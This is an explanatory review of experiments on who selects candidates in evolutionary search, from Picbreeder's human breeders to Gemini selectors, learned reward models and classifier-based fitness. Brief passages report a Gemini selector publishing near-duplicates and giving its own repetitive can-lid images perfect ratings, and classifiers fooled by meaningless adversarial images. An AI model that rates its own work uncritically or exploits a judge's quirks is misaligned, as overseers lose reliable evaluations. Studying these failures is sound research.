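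The archive doesn't show which feature of Picbreeder was responsible for its contents. People's taste, the networks' bias towards symmetry, branching and the front page all operated together, and the site ran only once. Another group of users might have filled the archive with different things, especially if its most prolific member had different interests. The published statistics also leave out sessions that users abandoned, so we can't use them to work out how often breeding failed.

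Most visitors only looked at the pictures, and the users who bred them were volunteers who enjoyed it enough to continue. The same community made the pictures and rated them. Its members may have valued a vague likeness to a skull because they knew how hard it was to breed one, and an outsider might not have been impressed. Secretan and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures remain very different from traditional art and that other evolutionary systems had produced images at least as attractive.

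Stanley, who bred the car, had also helped design NEAT and the site. He knew that a picture could change into something else and could recognise the wheels when they appeared, so his discovery of the car is poor evidence of what an ordinary visitor would have noticed.

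## Experiments that replaced the people who choose

Researchers have since tried to get results comparable to Picbreeder's without its volunteers. They have bred towards known Picbreeder images, trained networks to draw those images directly, and let vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, use a rebuilt version of the site.

### Breeding towards a known image

Woolley and Stanley used six greyscale Picbreeder images as targets for an automatic search. They kept the site's type of network and its NEAT code but replaced the user with a formula that scored each candidate's likeness to the target. They also raised the population from 15 to 150, allowed up to 30,000 generations, and ran the search 20 times for each target.

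The formula compares the brightness of each pixel on a 128 × 128 grid and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If one of these features has the value c in the candidate and t in the target, the difference counts as 1 − e^(−5|c − t|). The average over all features is the error E, and the fitness is 1 − E². An exact copy scores 1, and a run succeeded if an image scored above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley describe this threshold as an average error of 5.75 per cent, but that figure follows only if E isn't squared. With the square, the threshold is more lenient than they say, because an image that missed every feature by nearly 14 per cent would still reach it.

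| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations on Picbreeder | Mean generations in successful runs | Functions and connections, Picbreeder | Functions and connections, successful runs (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 6 and 5 | 19.5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 and 7 | 20.3 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 10 and 16 | 18 and 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | – | 9 and 12 | – |
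| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 25 and 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 23 and 57 | – |

At 15 images per generation, the Skull's lineage passed through about 1,100 candidates. Each automatic run scored up to 4.5 million candidates without reproducing it. The formula could guide a search, however. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the Simple image and left only five weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, with a median of 135 generations. Network size doesn't fully explain the failures. The Warp has a smaller network than the Eye and took only five generations on Picbreeder, yet no run reproduced it.

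Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target. The image that became the Eye looked nothing like an eye for roughly the first seven of its 12 generations, and the user kept it because it was appealing in itself. A formula that measures likeness to an eye gives such images low scores, and a more accurate formula would penalise them more. In the one run that reached the Eye, the intermediate images resembled it from early on. Woolley and Stanley argue that the search improved the likeness by correcting one small part at a time, and that each correction made the network a little larger. They think this is why the successful runs ended with such large networks.

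The network sizes are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. Woolley and Stanley print the best networks from ten runs per target, and most have around 20 functions and 25 connections, whatever the target. That is far more than the Crescent needs, but the Skull runs ended with 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original Skull. The similar sizes may be due to the search's settings as much as to having a target.

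The comparison is also flawed because the experiment removed the people and added a target at the same time. Picbreeder's users never had to find the Skull, since any appealing image would do. Woolley and Stanley say that a person trying to breed the Skull again from scratch would find it virtually impossible. Their results therefore show that a particular image is hard to reach by this method, but they can't show that people are needed to find interesting ones. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* acknowledges that the interpretation has been controversial.

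*Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2019) kept the target but used quality-diversity search, which can preserve useful ancestors even if they look little like the target. The paper reports that this approach "far outperforms" objective-based search at matching images that users had evolved. Since this search had no human selectors either, at least some of the earlier search's failure must have come from how it discarded candidates. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that the comparison was with a search on a single measure of image similarity, and that few studies have tested quality-diversity methods against searches with several objectives, so a different kind of automatic search might have done just as well.

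### The same skull from two networks

Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Kumar and colleagues used it to train a network with the Skull as the target. They rearranged the Picbreeder network into regular layers without changing its picture, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it to give the right colour at every pixel. The new network's picture was effectively identical to the original.

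An automatic method can therefore reach the Skull as a fixed target. Gradient descent failed to reproduce the images when Kumar and colleagues ran it on the original, irregular network structures from Picbreeder. It succeeded with the layered version, but its layout came from a network that users had bred.

Kumar and colleagues were mainly interested in how the two networks produced the picture. They describe the trained network as having a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network computes one idea in several disconnected pieces, for example by computing the left and right sides of a symmetrical skull separately. It is entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it, for example if changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees behind them. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation,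 in which the network computes each idea once and can vary it without disturbing the rest.

Kumar and colleagues compared the networks by drawing the output of every hidden node as an image and varying single weights to see how the skull changed. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different nodes correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The trained network shows no symmetry in any of the 12 layers before its output, and changes to its weights smear or break the picture.

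The difference persisted when Kumar and colleagues trained networks with a more standard mathematical function in their nodes, and when they varied weights in random combinations rather than one at a time. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes the phenomenon in causal terms, as two networks that can match in everything an observer sees but respond differently when someone intervenes in them.

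The comparison covers three Picbreeder images, the Skull and two others, and relies largely on looking at pictures. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to print. They tried to show both networks at their best while keeping the examples representative, and they published the complete set so others can check. The Skull is also one of the most celebrated images on the site, so a random sample from the archive would give a better idea of how common such tidy networks are.

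Even if the difference is general, human selection may not be the cause. The Picbreeder network also started small and grew, and it had no fixed target. Breeding by mutation may also have favoured networks that tolerate random changes to their weights, a pressure that gradient descent lacks. Varying the weights therefore exposes the evolved network to a kind of change its ancestors had repeatedly survived, but which is new to the trained network.

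Kumar and colleagues stress the order of discovery. The Skull's ancestors were symmetrical, and later face-like, before anyone saw a skull, so the final network inherited those regularities. They say the role of NEAT is not well understood, but they take the oversized networks in Woolley and Stanley's experiment as a hint that having no target matters more than NEAT does. However, those networks were only for the three simplest images, because no run reached the others.

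Kumar and colleagues also suspect, on much thinner evidence, that large language models have fractured representations. In one example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they argue that better coverage in the training data could hide a fractured representation without repairing it. This is possible, but it means that correct answers can't count as evidence against the hypothesis, and testing it would require looking inside the models.

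### A vision-language model as the user

Neither of these approaches has anything that makes choices as Picbreeder's users did. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro make the selections in place of users. At the start of a session, the model views 100 archived images, drawn from categories like those on Picbreeder's front page, and either branches from one or starts from scratch. It then breeds images with the original site's controls and publishes one with a title. Separate instances of the model rate images from one to five.

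Earle and colleagues ran each setting six times with different random seeds, with 2,000 sessions per run. Using models avoids human fatigue but costs money. Earle and colleagues estimate that an archive of about 10,000 images would cost around $10,000 if each model's whole session were kept in memory.

The model had more direction than the Picbreeder users it replaced, although the paper describes the system as having no explicit global objective. Its standing instructions were to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects" and to spend a specified share of its time working in greyscale, whereas a Picbreeder user was free to prefer an abstract pattern.

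The models also had less freedom over when to stop. In early trials they published almost at once and kept submitting slight variations of an image, even after a warning. Earle and colleagues therefore fixed every session at 20 generations.

They compared the archives on four measures:

- Semantic recall is meant to show how well an archive covers 1,824 common objects. A separate model places object names and images in the same mathematical space, and the measure combines the scores of the best-matching image for each name.
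- Visual coverage measures how varied the images look. The program picks 100 widely spaced images and finds how large a circle it must draw around each one for the circles to include the whole archive. A more varied archive needs larger circles.
- Semantic coverage applies the same procedure to one-sentence captions that Gemini writes for the images.
- Tree balance describes how evenly the family tree of published images divides. It is low when most images descend from a few favourites.

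Earle and colleagues define semantic recall as a distance, which would make low scores better, but they treat high scores as better throughout. They describe a companion measure as a similarity, so semantic recall is probably one too. On that reading, a higher number is better for the first three measures in this table:

| Who or what chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
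|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (the Picbreeder archive) | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model with default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model with 1,000 prompted personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

With default settings, the model bred recognisable objects almost as well as people did, as measured by semantic recall. But its archives were hardly more varied than those produced by random choice, with dozens of minor variations on the same few forms, especially foxes and fishbones.

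The model also kept branching from the same images and was less likely than people to start from scratch, which explains its low score for tree balance. Random choice scores highest on this measure because it spreads branches evenly, so a high score isn't a sign of quality.

### Noise, memory and personalities

Earle and colleagues then changed the model's behaviour in three ways, hoping to recover some of what they saw in the human archive. They first replaced some of its selections with random ones. When they replaced one in four, visual coverage rose from 0.614 to 0.638 and semantic coverage from 0.696 to 0.717, with no loss of semantic recall. With more random selections, the images became harder to recognise. When every selection was random, recall fell to 0.082, slightly above the 0.080 when every decision was random. The model still decided where to branch and how to rate images, and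 those decisions alone seem to have given the search some direction.

Adding random choices did little to broaden the family trees, and Earle and colleagues describe the model as persistently favouring one image from whatever set it sees. However, the random choices applied only within sessions. The model still picked the starting image for every branch, so the experiment didn't directly disrupt the selection pattern that made the trees narrow.

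Memory had a less regular effect. By default, the model saw its current screen and the one before. With only the current screen, it often published duplicates, and visual coverage fell to 0.527, well below the coverage from random choice. A memory of ten earlier steps was also worse than a memory of one, and it filled several runs with near-photographic pictures of drink cans seen from above. The team's project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), shows the top-rated list from one of these runs, where every image is a can lid with a perfect average rating of 5.00. The ratings did not correct the repetition because the same model made and rated the images.

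A model with its whole session in memory did better, with visual coverage of 0.595 and semantic coverage of 0.697. But this was also the only setting whose instructions required the model to explain how its chosen image differed from the rest of the archive and to avoid publishing anything redundant or boring. The improvement could have come from these instructions, the longer memory or both.

The most effective change was to give the model different personalities. Earle and colleagues had a second model write 1,000 short descriptions, such as "You act like a joyful dancer moving to an unseen rhythm", and added one at random to each session's instructions. They told the second model to avoid explicit goals, but some of its descriptions come close to having one, such as searching for a shape that resembles a kite.

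With only ten personalities, the archive split into areas dominated by individual personalities. One, looking for the red of terracotta clay, produced many nearly identical red squares. With 100 personalities, semantic recall reached 0.089, the same as the human archive, and visual coverage rose to 0.659. With 1,000, semantic coverage was slightly above the human score. Earle and colleagues suggest that a personality in such a large group rarely finds its own kind of image among the 100 images on offer and has to build on another's.

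In the archives with many personalities, 10 to 20 per cent of the images were noise, with fine-grained, mostly grey patterns that a person can't interpret. Such images hardly ever appeared in other settings. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which exploit quirks in how a model processes images. They speculate that the patterns survive because many personalities can each read their own preference into them. To test this, they propose having a model caption the same image repeatedly and checking whether the captions keep changing.

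These patterns cast doubt on the semantic coverage score. The measure depends on finding about a hundred captions that are far apart, and the patterns make up 10 to 20 per cent of a 2,000-image archive, or 200 to 400 images. If Gemini describes each meaningless pattern differently, the patterns alone could supply all of those captions. Earle and colleagues report that this kind of noise gets the highest semantic coverage by a wide margin. Recalculating the score without the patterns would show how much variety remains.

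### Whether people contributed something the models lack

Earle and colleagues find the human archive more evocative and diverse, and its images sharper and more refined. They also judge that people took bolder steps between published images. They compare the human lineage that went from a face to a car with a model's lineage that reached a car through a chrome bird, a driver's seat and a dashboard. The model's route looks more cautious once it reaches the seat, but a bird isn't an obvious ancestor for a car, and one pair of lineages can't establish a general difference.

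The scores only partly support this impression. Some model settings match or exceed the human archive on semantic recall and semantic coverage, within the variation between runs. On visual coverage, the human archive scores higher than every model setting, by 0.016 in the closest case. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 0.010 across the six runs in that setting, which puts the human archive about 1.6 standard deviations above their average. That would be fairly high for a single run, but not extraordinary. There is only one human archive, so nobody knows how much such archives would vary.

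The measures also depend on the impression they are supposed to test, because Earle and colleagues designed them to capture what they thought gave the human archive its special quality. A result favouring that archive partly shows that they succeeded in putting their view into numbers. They suggest controlled studies in which people judge the archives. Such studies would provide a separate check, particularly if the judges didn't know who or what had made the images.

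Unlike Picbreeder's users, the model also saw only a fixed sample of the archive, without titles or tags, and had to publish after 20 generations, whether or not it had anything worth keeping. That rule may have caused some of the unfinished-looking images. But the rule exists because the model chose badly when it was free to decide when to publish, so people may have been better at judging when an image was ready.

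The choice of model also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro, though newer, was a worse selector than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept choosing mushroom-like forms. Two smaller Qwen models produced almost nothing but noise. The models differed so much that these results can't settle how later ones would perform.

People may also matter less for the internal structure of the networks than Kumar and colleagues' comparison suggests. One of the model-run archives contained a rough skull, and Earle and colleagues varied its weights in the same way. Unlike the skull from gradient descent, this one changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but no weight clearly opened a mouth or closed an eye. But Earle and colleagues printed the weights that changed the most pixels, while Kumar and colleagues looked for those that showed each network at its best. A weight that only closes one eye changes few pixels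 and could easily have been left out. Earle and colleagues also tested only one skull, and it was not the one Kumar and colleagues had used.

The human archive came from hundreds of people, while every personality in the experiment was the same model with a different sentence in its instructions. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of using people rather than a model from the effect of having many selectors rather than one. Picbreeder's most prolific user published more images than a whole model run did. If the records identify that user's images, researchers could score them as the archive of a single human selector. A score close to the default model's would suggest that much of the human advantage came from having many people.

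## Experiments that added people to an automatic search

The attempts to replace Picbreeder's users also changed other parts of the search. Running a search with and without people's input shows more directly what they add. Researchers have done this with robots in mazes, walking robots, pictures and toy cars, though some of the comparisons are much better controlled than others.

### Picking robots in a maze

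In one well-known test, a simulated robot has 400 time steps to drive through a maze. Six sensors measure its distance to the walls, and four detect the direction of the goal. A small neural network turns these readings into steering and speed, and NEAT, the method behind Picbreeder, evolves the network. A search that scores robots by how close they finish to the goal tends to fail, because a robot stuck in a dead end near the goal scores better than one that turns away to get around the wall.

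In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley let people steer this search. Their method, novelty-assisted interactive evolution, has four steps:

1. The program shows the user how 12 robots behave in the maze.
2. The user selects the ones that look promising.
3. The user chooses one of three operations. "Step" breeds new robots directly from the selected ones, as in ordinary interactive evolution. "Novelty" makes 250 variants of the selected robots and runs a novelty search in the background. It collects robots that finish in places unlike those reached earlier in the session, until it has enough to fill the screen. "Optimize" starts from the selected robots and searches for ones that finish closer to the goal, until one succeeds or the user stops it.
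4. The program displays the results, and the user selects again.

Six people who already knew about evolutionary algorithms each evolved five solutions to a medium maze and five to a hard one, which gave 30 runs per maze. Woolley and Stanley compared these with 30 runs each of three automatic searches. The first rewarded novelty, the second rewarded closeness to the goal, and the third rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route. Woolley and Stanley included the third search because a person looking down on the maze can see the route, which might give that person an unfair advantage.

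| Search | Mean evaluations, medium maze | Mean hidden nodes, medium maze | Mean evaluations, hard maze | Mean hidden nodes, hard maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person choosing robots and operations | 6,729 | 0.23 | 7,481 | 0.5 |
| Novelty | 22,116 | 3.2 | 33,320 | 3.3 |
| Waypoints | 22,594 | 3.0 | 26,954 | 3.5 |
| Closeness to the goal | 55,066 | 2.9 | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded | – |

With a person involved, the search needed about 30 per cent as many evaluations as novelty search in the medium maze and 22 per cent as many in the hard one. It also saved time, even though the program had to wait for the user. In the hard maze, a run with a person took 402 seconds on average, and novelty search took about 3.5 times as long. Users made only about 30 choices per run.

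The networks were also much smaller. They all started without hidden nodes, and the 30 human-guided solutions to the medium maze had about seven in total, so at least 23 had none. The shorter searches may explain some of this, since every new robot had a 5 per cent chance of gaining a node. But in the medium maze, the search for closeness to the goal used more than twice as many evaluations as novelty search and ended with slightly fewer nodes, so search length can't be the whole explanation.

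The users' view of the route doesn't fully explain their advantage either, because the waypoint search had the same information and still needed over three times as many evaluations. Woolley and Stanley argue that a robot that gets further along the route isn't always the better one to breed from, because its way of driving may not lead any further. A user can notice an unnecessary loop in a robot's path, but it would be hard to write a formula that detects such loops. Woolley and Stanley expect people to have similar insights in other tasks, such as seeing that a walking robot's leg movements are promising even though it falls over. They had not tested this, and a maze seen from above is unusually easy to judge.

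The experiment also lacked an automatic search that could switch between the three operations. Users chose Novelty for 48 per cent of their decisions in the medium maze and 59 per cent in the hard one. They could also restart when they felt stuck, but the evaluations they had already used still counted. Switching and restarting may have saved evaluations regardless of which robots the users picked. A program that selected robots at random and used the operations in the same proportions would help separate these effects from the effect of the users' choice of robots.

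### Supplying the first designs

People can also contribute only before the search starts. In *EvoRobogami*, Huang, Howard and colleagues (2022) asked 13 students with some experience of robot design to build simulated walking robots with two to six legs. The students designed robots for flat ground, a series of bumps, and a valley with one vertical and one sloping wall. They could watch each robot walk and revise it up to ten times per terrain. A robot's score was the distance it moved forward in 30 simulated seconds, minus half the distance it drifted sideways.

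MAP-Elites then evolved the robots for 2,000 iterations, making 30 new designs in each. Its map had 400 cells, which separated robots by body length and by how much their leg lengths varied. The search began with 30 designs, of which 0, 5, 15, 25 or 30 came from the students and the rest were random. Huang and colleagues used only the students' best designs, with a limit on how many could come from one person, and ran each mixture ten times per terrain. The mixture with 25 human designs generally did best on the first two terrains:

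| Terrain | Best student design | Best evolved robot, random start | Best evolved robot, 25 student designs | Mean score across the map, random start | Mean score across the map, 25 student designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 11.96 | 12.19 | 17.29 | 6.50 | 8.09 |
| Bumps | 9.20 | 10.68 | 13.89 | 5.79 | 6.25 |
| Valley | 3.14 | 13.45 | 10.84 | 6.52 | 5.83 |

(The figures for the best evolved robot are averages over the ten runs.)

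The students' designs raised the best score by 42 per cent on flat ground and 30 per cent on the bumps, but in the valley the best score was 19 per cent lower. Most of the students had little idea what would work there, and their designs started the search in a poor region. Huang and colleagues conclude that human input was "beneficial to evolution in all cases", which doesn't fit their own figures. They report that the best valley robots progressed indistinguishably across mixtures, so the 19 per cent drop may be due to chance. However, the random start had a significantly higher mean score in the valley than almost all the mixtures with human designs.

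On flat ground, the search with 25 human designs needed an average of 1,480 iterations for its top designs to match the final level of those from the random-start search. This saved about a quarter of a six-hour run, but the students' training alone had taken over four hours in total. For a single run, the better robots are therefore a stronger argument for involving people than the time saved.

Human designs also narrowed the search at first. Most of the students' robots were symmetrical and fell into a small part of the map. On the bumps, the search filled 90 per cent of the map after 64 iterations when it started from random designs, 122 when the starting set included 25 human designs, and 174 when it started from human designs alone. Every run filled the whole map within 400 iterations, so the narrowing didn't last in the two traits the map recorded, body length and variation in leg length.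 It could have lasted in other traits. If the human designs had led the search to favour four-legged robots, for example, the map could have filled without showing it.

A program can also supply the first designs and leave the selection to people. In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen tried this with greyscale pictures drawn by networks like Picbreeder's. Some runs began with random networks, and others began with pictures from an automatic search for rare combinations of features such as symmetry and brightness. In both cases, paid workers rated the pictures for ten generations. A separate evaluation then compared the workers' favourites from the first and last generations. The final pictures from runs that began with the automatic search's pictures received significantly higher ratings than either their own starting pictures or the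 final pictures from random starts.

The program's pictures gave people better material to rate than random shapes, much as the students' robots gave MAP-Elites a better start on flat ground. The valley is the only one of these cases where the supplier of the first designs was bad at the task, and there, starting from those designs hindered the search.

### Paying people to choose

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. For each task, a worker earned five cents for rating the appeal of nine images from one to five. Five workers rated each generation, so a run of ten generations cost $2.50. The experiments used 2,300 tasks in total, which comes to $115 before any fees.

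At this rate, with one worker per generation, 10,000 sessions of 20 generations would cost $10,000, the same as Earle and colleagues' estimate for an archive of that size bred by a model. The comparison is rough because pay and model prices change and the workers saw fewer images at a time, but it suggests that cost alone was not an overwhelming reason to replace people.

Lehman and Miikkulainen first tried averaging the five workers' ratings, but this favoured mediocre pictures over divisive ones. They instead gave each picture offspring according to how many workers had rated it highest. A picture that two of the five strongly supported could then keep evolving.

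Hiring many people also avoided user fatigue. Of the 620 workers who rated evolved pictures, 419 did only one task, and 65 did more than four. But this meant hardly anyone followed a picture as it changed. Stanley could switch from alien faces to cars because he was watching the whole session. The workers only had to rate how appealing a picture was at that moment, not what it might become.

Workers can also test decisions that a system's designers would otherwise make alone. Lehman and Miikkulainen repeated their experiment with a single S-shaped function in place of the varied mathematical functions in their networks. Workers rated the resulting pictures significantly lower. The designers of a site like Picbreeder could use such a test to choose functions before opening the site to the public, and rely less on their own taste.

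In the last experiment, workers rated different arrangements of the same four images. Lehman and Miikkulainen picked this task because it was dull and unlikely to attract volunteers. The final layouts received significantly higher ratings than the first ones, but the search had started with all four images bunched near the top left corner. Each mutation moved one image by a random amount, so mutations might have spread the images out and improved the layout without any human choices. The experiment did not include a run with random selection to check this.

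### Designing alongside the search

In these experiments, people did a fixed job at a fixed point, but *From Metrics to Meaning* gave them more freedom. Its program, the Genetic Car Designer, evolves a group of 12 two-dimensional cars to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. The program can run by itself, but users can edit a car with sliders, add it to the next generation or choose cars from four galleries. Three galleries use MAP-Elites to show good cars with different wheel speeds, wheel sizes or body shapes. The fourth shows randomly chosen earlier cars.

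The public part of the study recorded 808 sessions. The data were anonymous, so some people may have contributed several. In half the sessions the user did nothing, which shows how the program performed without human input:

| What the user did | Share of sessions | Mean length | Mean improvement over the best starting car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7.3 minutes | 124% |
| Used only the editor | 36% | 12.1 minutes | 243% |
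| Used the editor and at least one gallery | 14% | 27.5 minutes | 420% |

Users sorted themselves into these groups, so comparing the groups is not a fair test of human input. People who used the galleries stayed almost four times as long as people who did nothing, and the program was evolving cars throughout. Dividing improvement by session length gives about 17 percentage points per minute without any input, 20 with the editor and 15 with the galleries. These rates aren't a fair comparison either, since progress usually slows over time, but they show how much the extra minutes could matter. The passive users had also chosen more complicated cars on average, and a few may have done nothing because their browser hid the controls.

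The research team has interpreted these data in two ways. The first version of the paper, *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (Walton, Evans and colleagues, 2024), found no convincing evidence that suggestions from MAP-Elites helped more than random ones, and no significant difference in improvement between people who used only the editor and people who also used the galleries. The revised version, *From Metrics to Meaning* (September 2025), presents the same averages but credits the MAP-Elites galleries with the better designs.

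The first interpretation fits the data better. Users did select more cars from the MAP-Elites galleries, which each supplied 15 to 23 per cent of selections, compared with 9 per cent for the random gallery. But every user had access to both kinds of gallery, so the final cars don't show the effect of either kind alone. Walton and colleagues also warn that the galleries showed different numbers of distinct cars, which could have affected how many cars users selected from each.

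The team then controlled session length in a laboratory study with 12 people who had studied or were studying engineering. They worked on the same course, with the same starting cars and a limit of 40 generations. Each had one MAP-Elites gallery and one random gallery, with neutral labels so they couldn't tell which was which. Nine people spent more time in the MAP-Elites gallery. Three took no cars from either gallery, and the other nine all took more from the MAP-Elites one.

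However, neither the time spent in a gallery nor the number of cars taken from it correlated significantly with how much the designs improved. With 12 participants, the study was likely to detect only a strong relationship, so the galleries may still have had a modest effect. Four participants preferred the MAP-Elites gallery overall, five preferred the random one and three had mixed views.

Some participants' comments showed that they understood little about the suggestions. One participant could not tell how the galleries affected the design, and others complained that the lists kept changing. Nine of the 12 said they trusted the program's results, mostly because the cars performed well. Several looked only for the highest score, but one picked some poor cars to explore new ideas, after finding that cars built to the participant's own idea of a good shape tended to do worse.

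Relying on the score is risky if the score can be wrong. In the public study, errors in the physics simulation or users tampering with the program could produce impossibly long distances. Someone who chose cars by score alone would have had good reason to keep those cars. The researchers calculated an upper limit, independent of the scores, on how far a car could travel and discarded sessions that exceeded it.

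### Timing and the type of input

The maze users made a choice every 10 to 13 seconds on average, including search time, so they could respond to what the search had just found. The students who designed walking robots could not do this once MAP-Elites started, and nobody could correct the poor start in the valley. To test whether people can recover from a bad first guess, a further experiment could let the students return after a few hundred iterations, look at the best robots so far and contribute new designs.

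Timing also affects whether a fixed goal is useful, because the same goal can mislead a search at the beginning and help to finish it. In the maze, closeness to the goal was a poor guide for a whole search, but users chose the operation that rewards it for 22 per cent of their decisions in the medium maze and 12 per cent in the hard one. Woolley and Stanley intended this operation for the end of a search, when a robot has found its way past the dead ends and only needs to improve. Users decided when to switch to it.

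The evidence is mixed on when suggestions help designers. One participant in the laboratory study found the galleries more useful towards the end, once their own edits had stopped improving the car. *From Metrics to Meaning* also cites an earlier study of 30 people designing screen layouts, who found suggestions helpful at the start and less so later. Suggestions may help at both stages, first by providing ideas and later by giving designers something to compare their work with.

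The types of input also require different knowledge. Recognising a promising robot in the maze requires understanding which behaviours could lead further, and supplying a starting design requires some idea of a good solution. Someone who rates a picture only has to know what they like, and can hardly be wrong about that, although their preference may lead the search nowhere interesting. The valley task is only weak evidence that supplying designs is the riskiest type of input, because it was also the only task where most participants clearly didn't know what would work. Nobody tested how well people pick intermediates in a task they misunderstand.

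The participants also had little reason to work against the search. The maze study used six people with relevant expertise, and the other small groups were students who had agreed to help. All the artifacts were easy to inspect, since a person can take in a robot's path, a picture or a car at a glance. A long computer program would take much more work to judge, and a brief look might reveal almost nothing about its faults.

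These experiments measured evaluations, distances, ratings and the time people spent, which are reasonable ways to judge guidance. None measured safety, so they don't show whether a person would notice that something had gone wrong and stop the search. The maze users came closest when they restarted a search that seemed stuck, but the study didn't assess whether they were right to do so. A direct test could include a simulator fault that lets a robot reach the goal by passing through a wall, and count how many users reject that robot.

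## Experiments in which a model judges in a person's place

A long search can require far more judgements than any person has time to make. Researchers have therefore trained models to predict what a person would choose, or used existing models that had learned something about people's tastes from text and pictures. The search then depends on how well the model's judgements match people's, including on candidates that nobody has looked at.

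### Learning preferences from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them a formula for success. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned from these choices to predict a reward for each moment of behaviour. The agent trained on the predicted rewards, and the person compared further clips of its new behaviour.

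The method needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If the reward model gives clip A a total reward of R_A and clip B a total of R_B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability because only the difference matters. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so a surprising choice changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95.

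On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to training on the real reward. Seven Atari games needed more, and the results with 5,500 human comparisons varied by game. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained by a similar method on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. The maze users similarly kept robots that looked promising. But a reward model can learn only what people can tell from the material they see. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to finish the first level from human comparisons, perhaps because a clip of a second or two is hard to interpret.

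The method is most useful when nobody can write a formula for the desired behavior. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips by making 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour.

### Learning what counts as different

A reward model puts everything on one scale from worse to better. MAP-Elites also needs to know which candidates are different enough to belong in separate cells, and designers usually choose those features by hand. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn them from judgements of similarity. An evaluator sees three candidates and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program gives each candidate a position on a map and adjusts the map to fit the answers. Its error for one answer is:

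max(0, m + D_near − D_far)

Here D_near is the distance from the first candidate to the one the evaluator found more similar, D_far is the distance to the other, and m is a margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 2.0 and 2.4, the error is 0.6. The error is zero when the less similar candidate is at least 1 further from the first than the more similar one is. The evaluator's answers therefore determine which candidates compete for the same cell, while a separate formula scores their quality.

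In the first two tests, a robot arm and a maze, a program simulated the human answers by comparing positions. These tests show whether the method can recover a measure the researchers already know. On the arm, with 1,000 simulated judgements, the final archive scored 56.4 out of 100 for quality and diversity combined. A search that used the true positions scored 74.8, and the best search that derived its map from the data alone scored 18.3. When Ding and colleagues reversed a fifth of the judgements, the score fell to 35.4. In the maze, the method scored 22.5 on the same scale, slightly below the 22.9 of the best search without judgements.

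The third test used the image generator Stable Diffusion to search for varied pictures that fit a text prompt. DreamSim, a model trained on 20,000 sets of three images that people had labelled, judged similarity. In a blind study with 100 prompts and 50 evaluations of each, people preferred the search's pictures in 58.4 per cent of cases, preferred the best-scoring pictures from ordinary sampling in 31.9 per cent, and were undecided in the rest. But the test didn't include a comparison with a MAP-Elites search that used a map from another source, so any search for variety might have done as well. For one prompt, an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most viewers found the search's pictures more diverse, but more than half preferred the other set.

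*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a similar method and reports that its learned measure matched human requirements much better than measures derived from data alone.

### Borrowing judgement from trained models

The Innovation Engine, which Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, needed no new human labels because it used a neural network that had already learned to sort photographs into categories. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) describes it as a quality-diversity search in which each category was a cell and the classifier's confidence was the fitness. The search produced images that looked like strawberries, televisions and doughnuts.

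*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) showed that the same arrangement could go badly wrong. It also used a classifier's confidence as the fitness, and some of its images came from the kind of network used on Picbreeder. The search found pictures that the classifier labelled with high confidence but people could not recognise. A person choosing parents by eye would have had no reason to keep them as pictures of strawberries or televisions.

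A classifier can also recognize only the categories in its training data. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), a paper on searching for sounds, describes the ultimate aim as an Innovation Engine that needs neither labelled data nor specialist knowledge. Language models brought Innovation Engines closer to that aim, because researchers could use words to ask them about almost anything.

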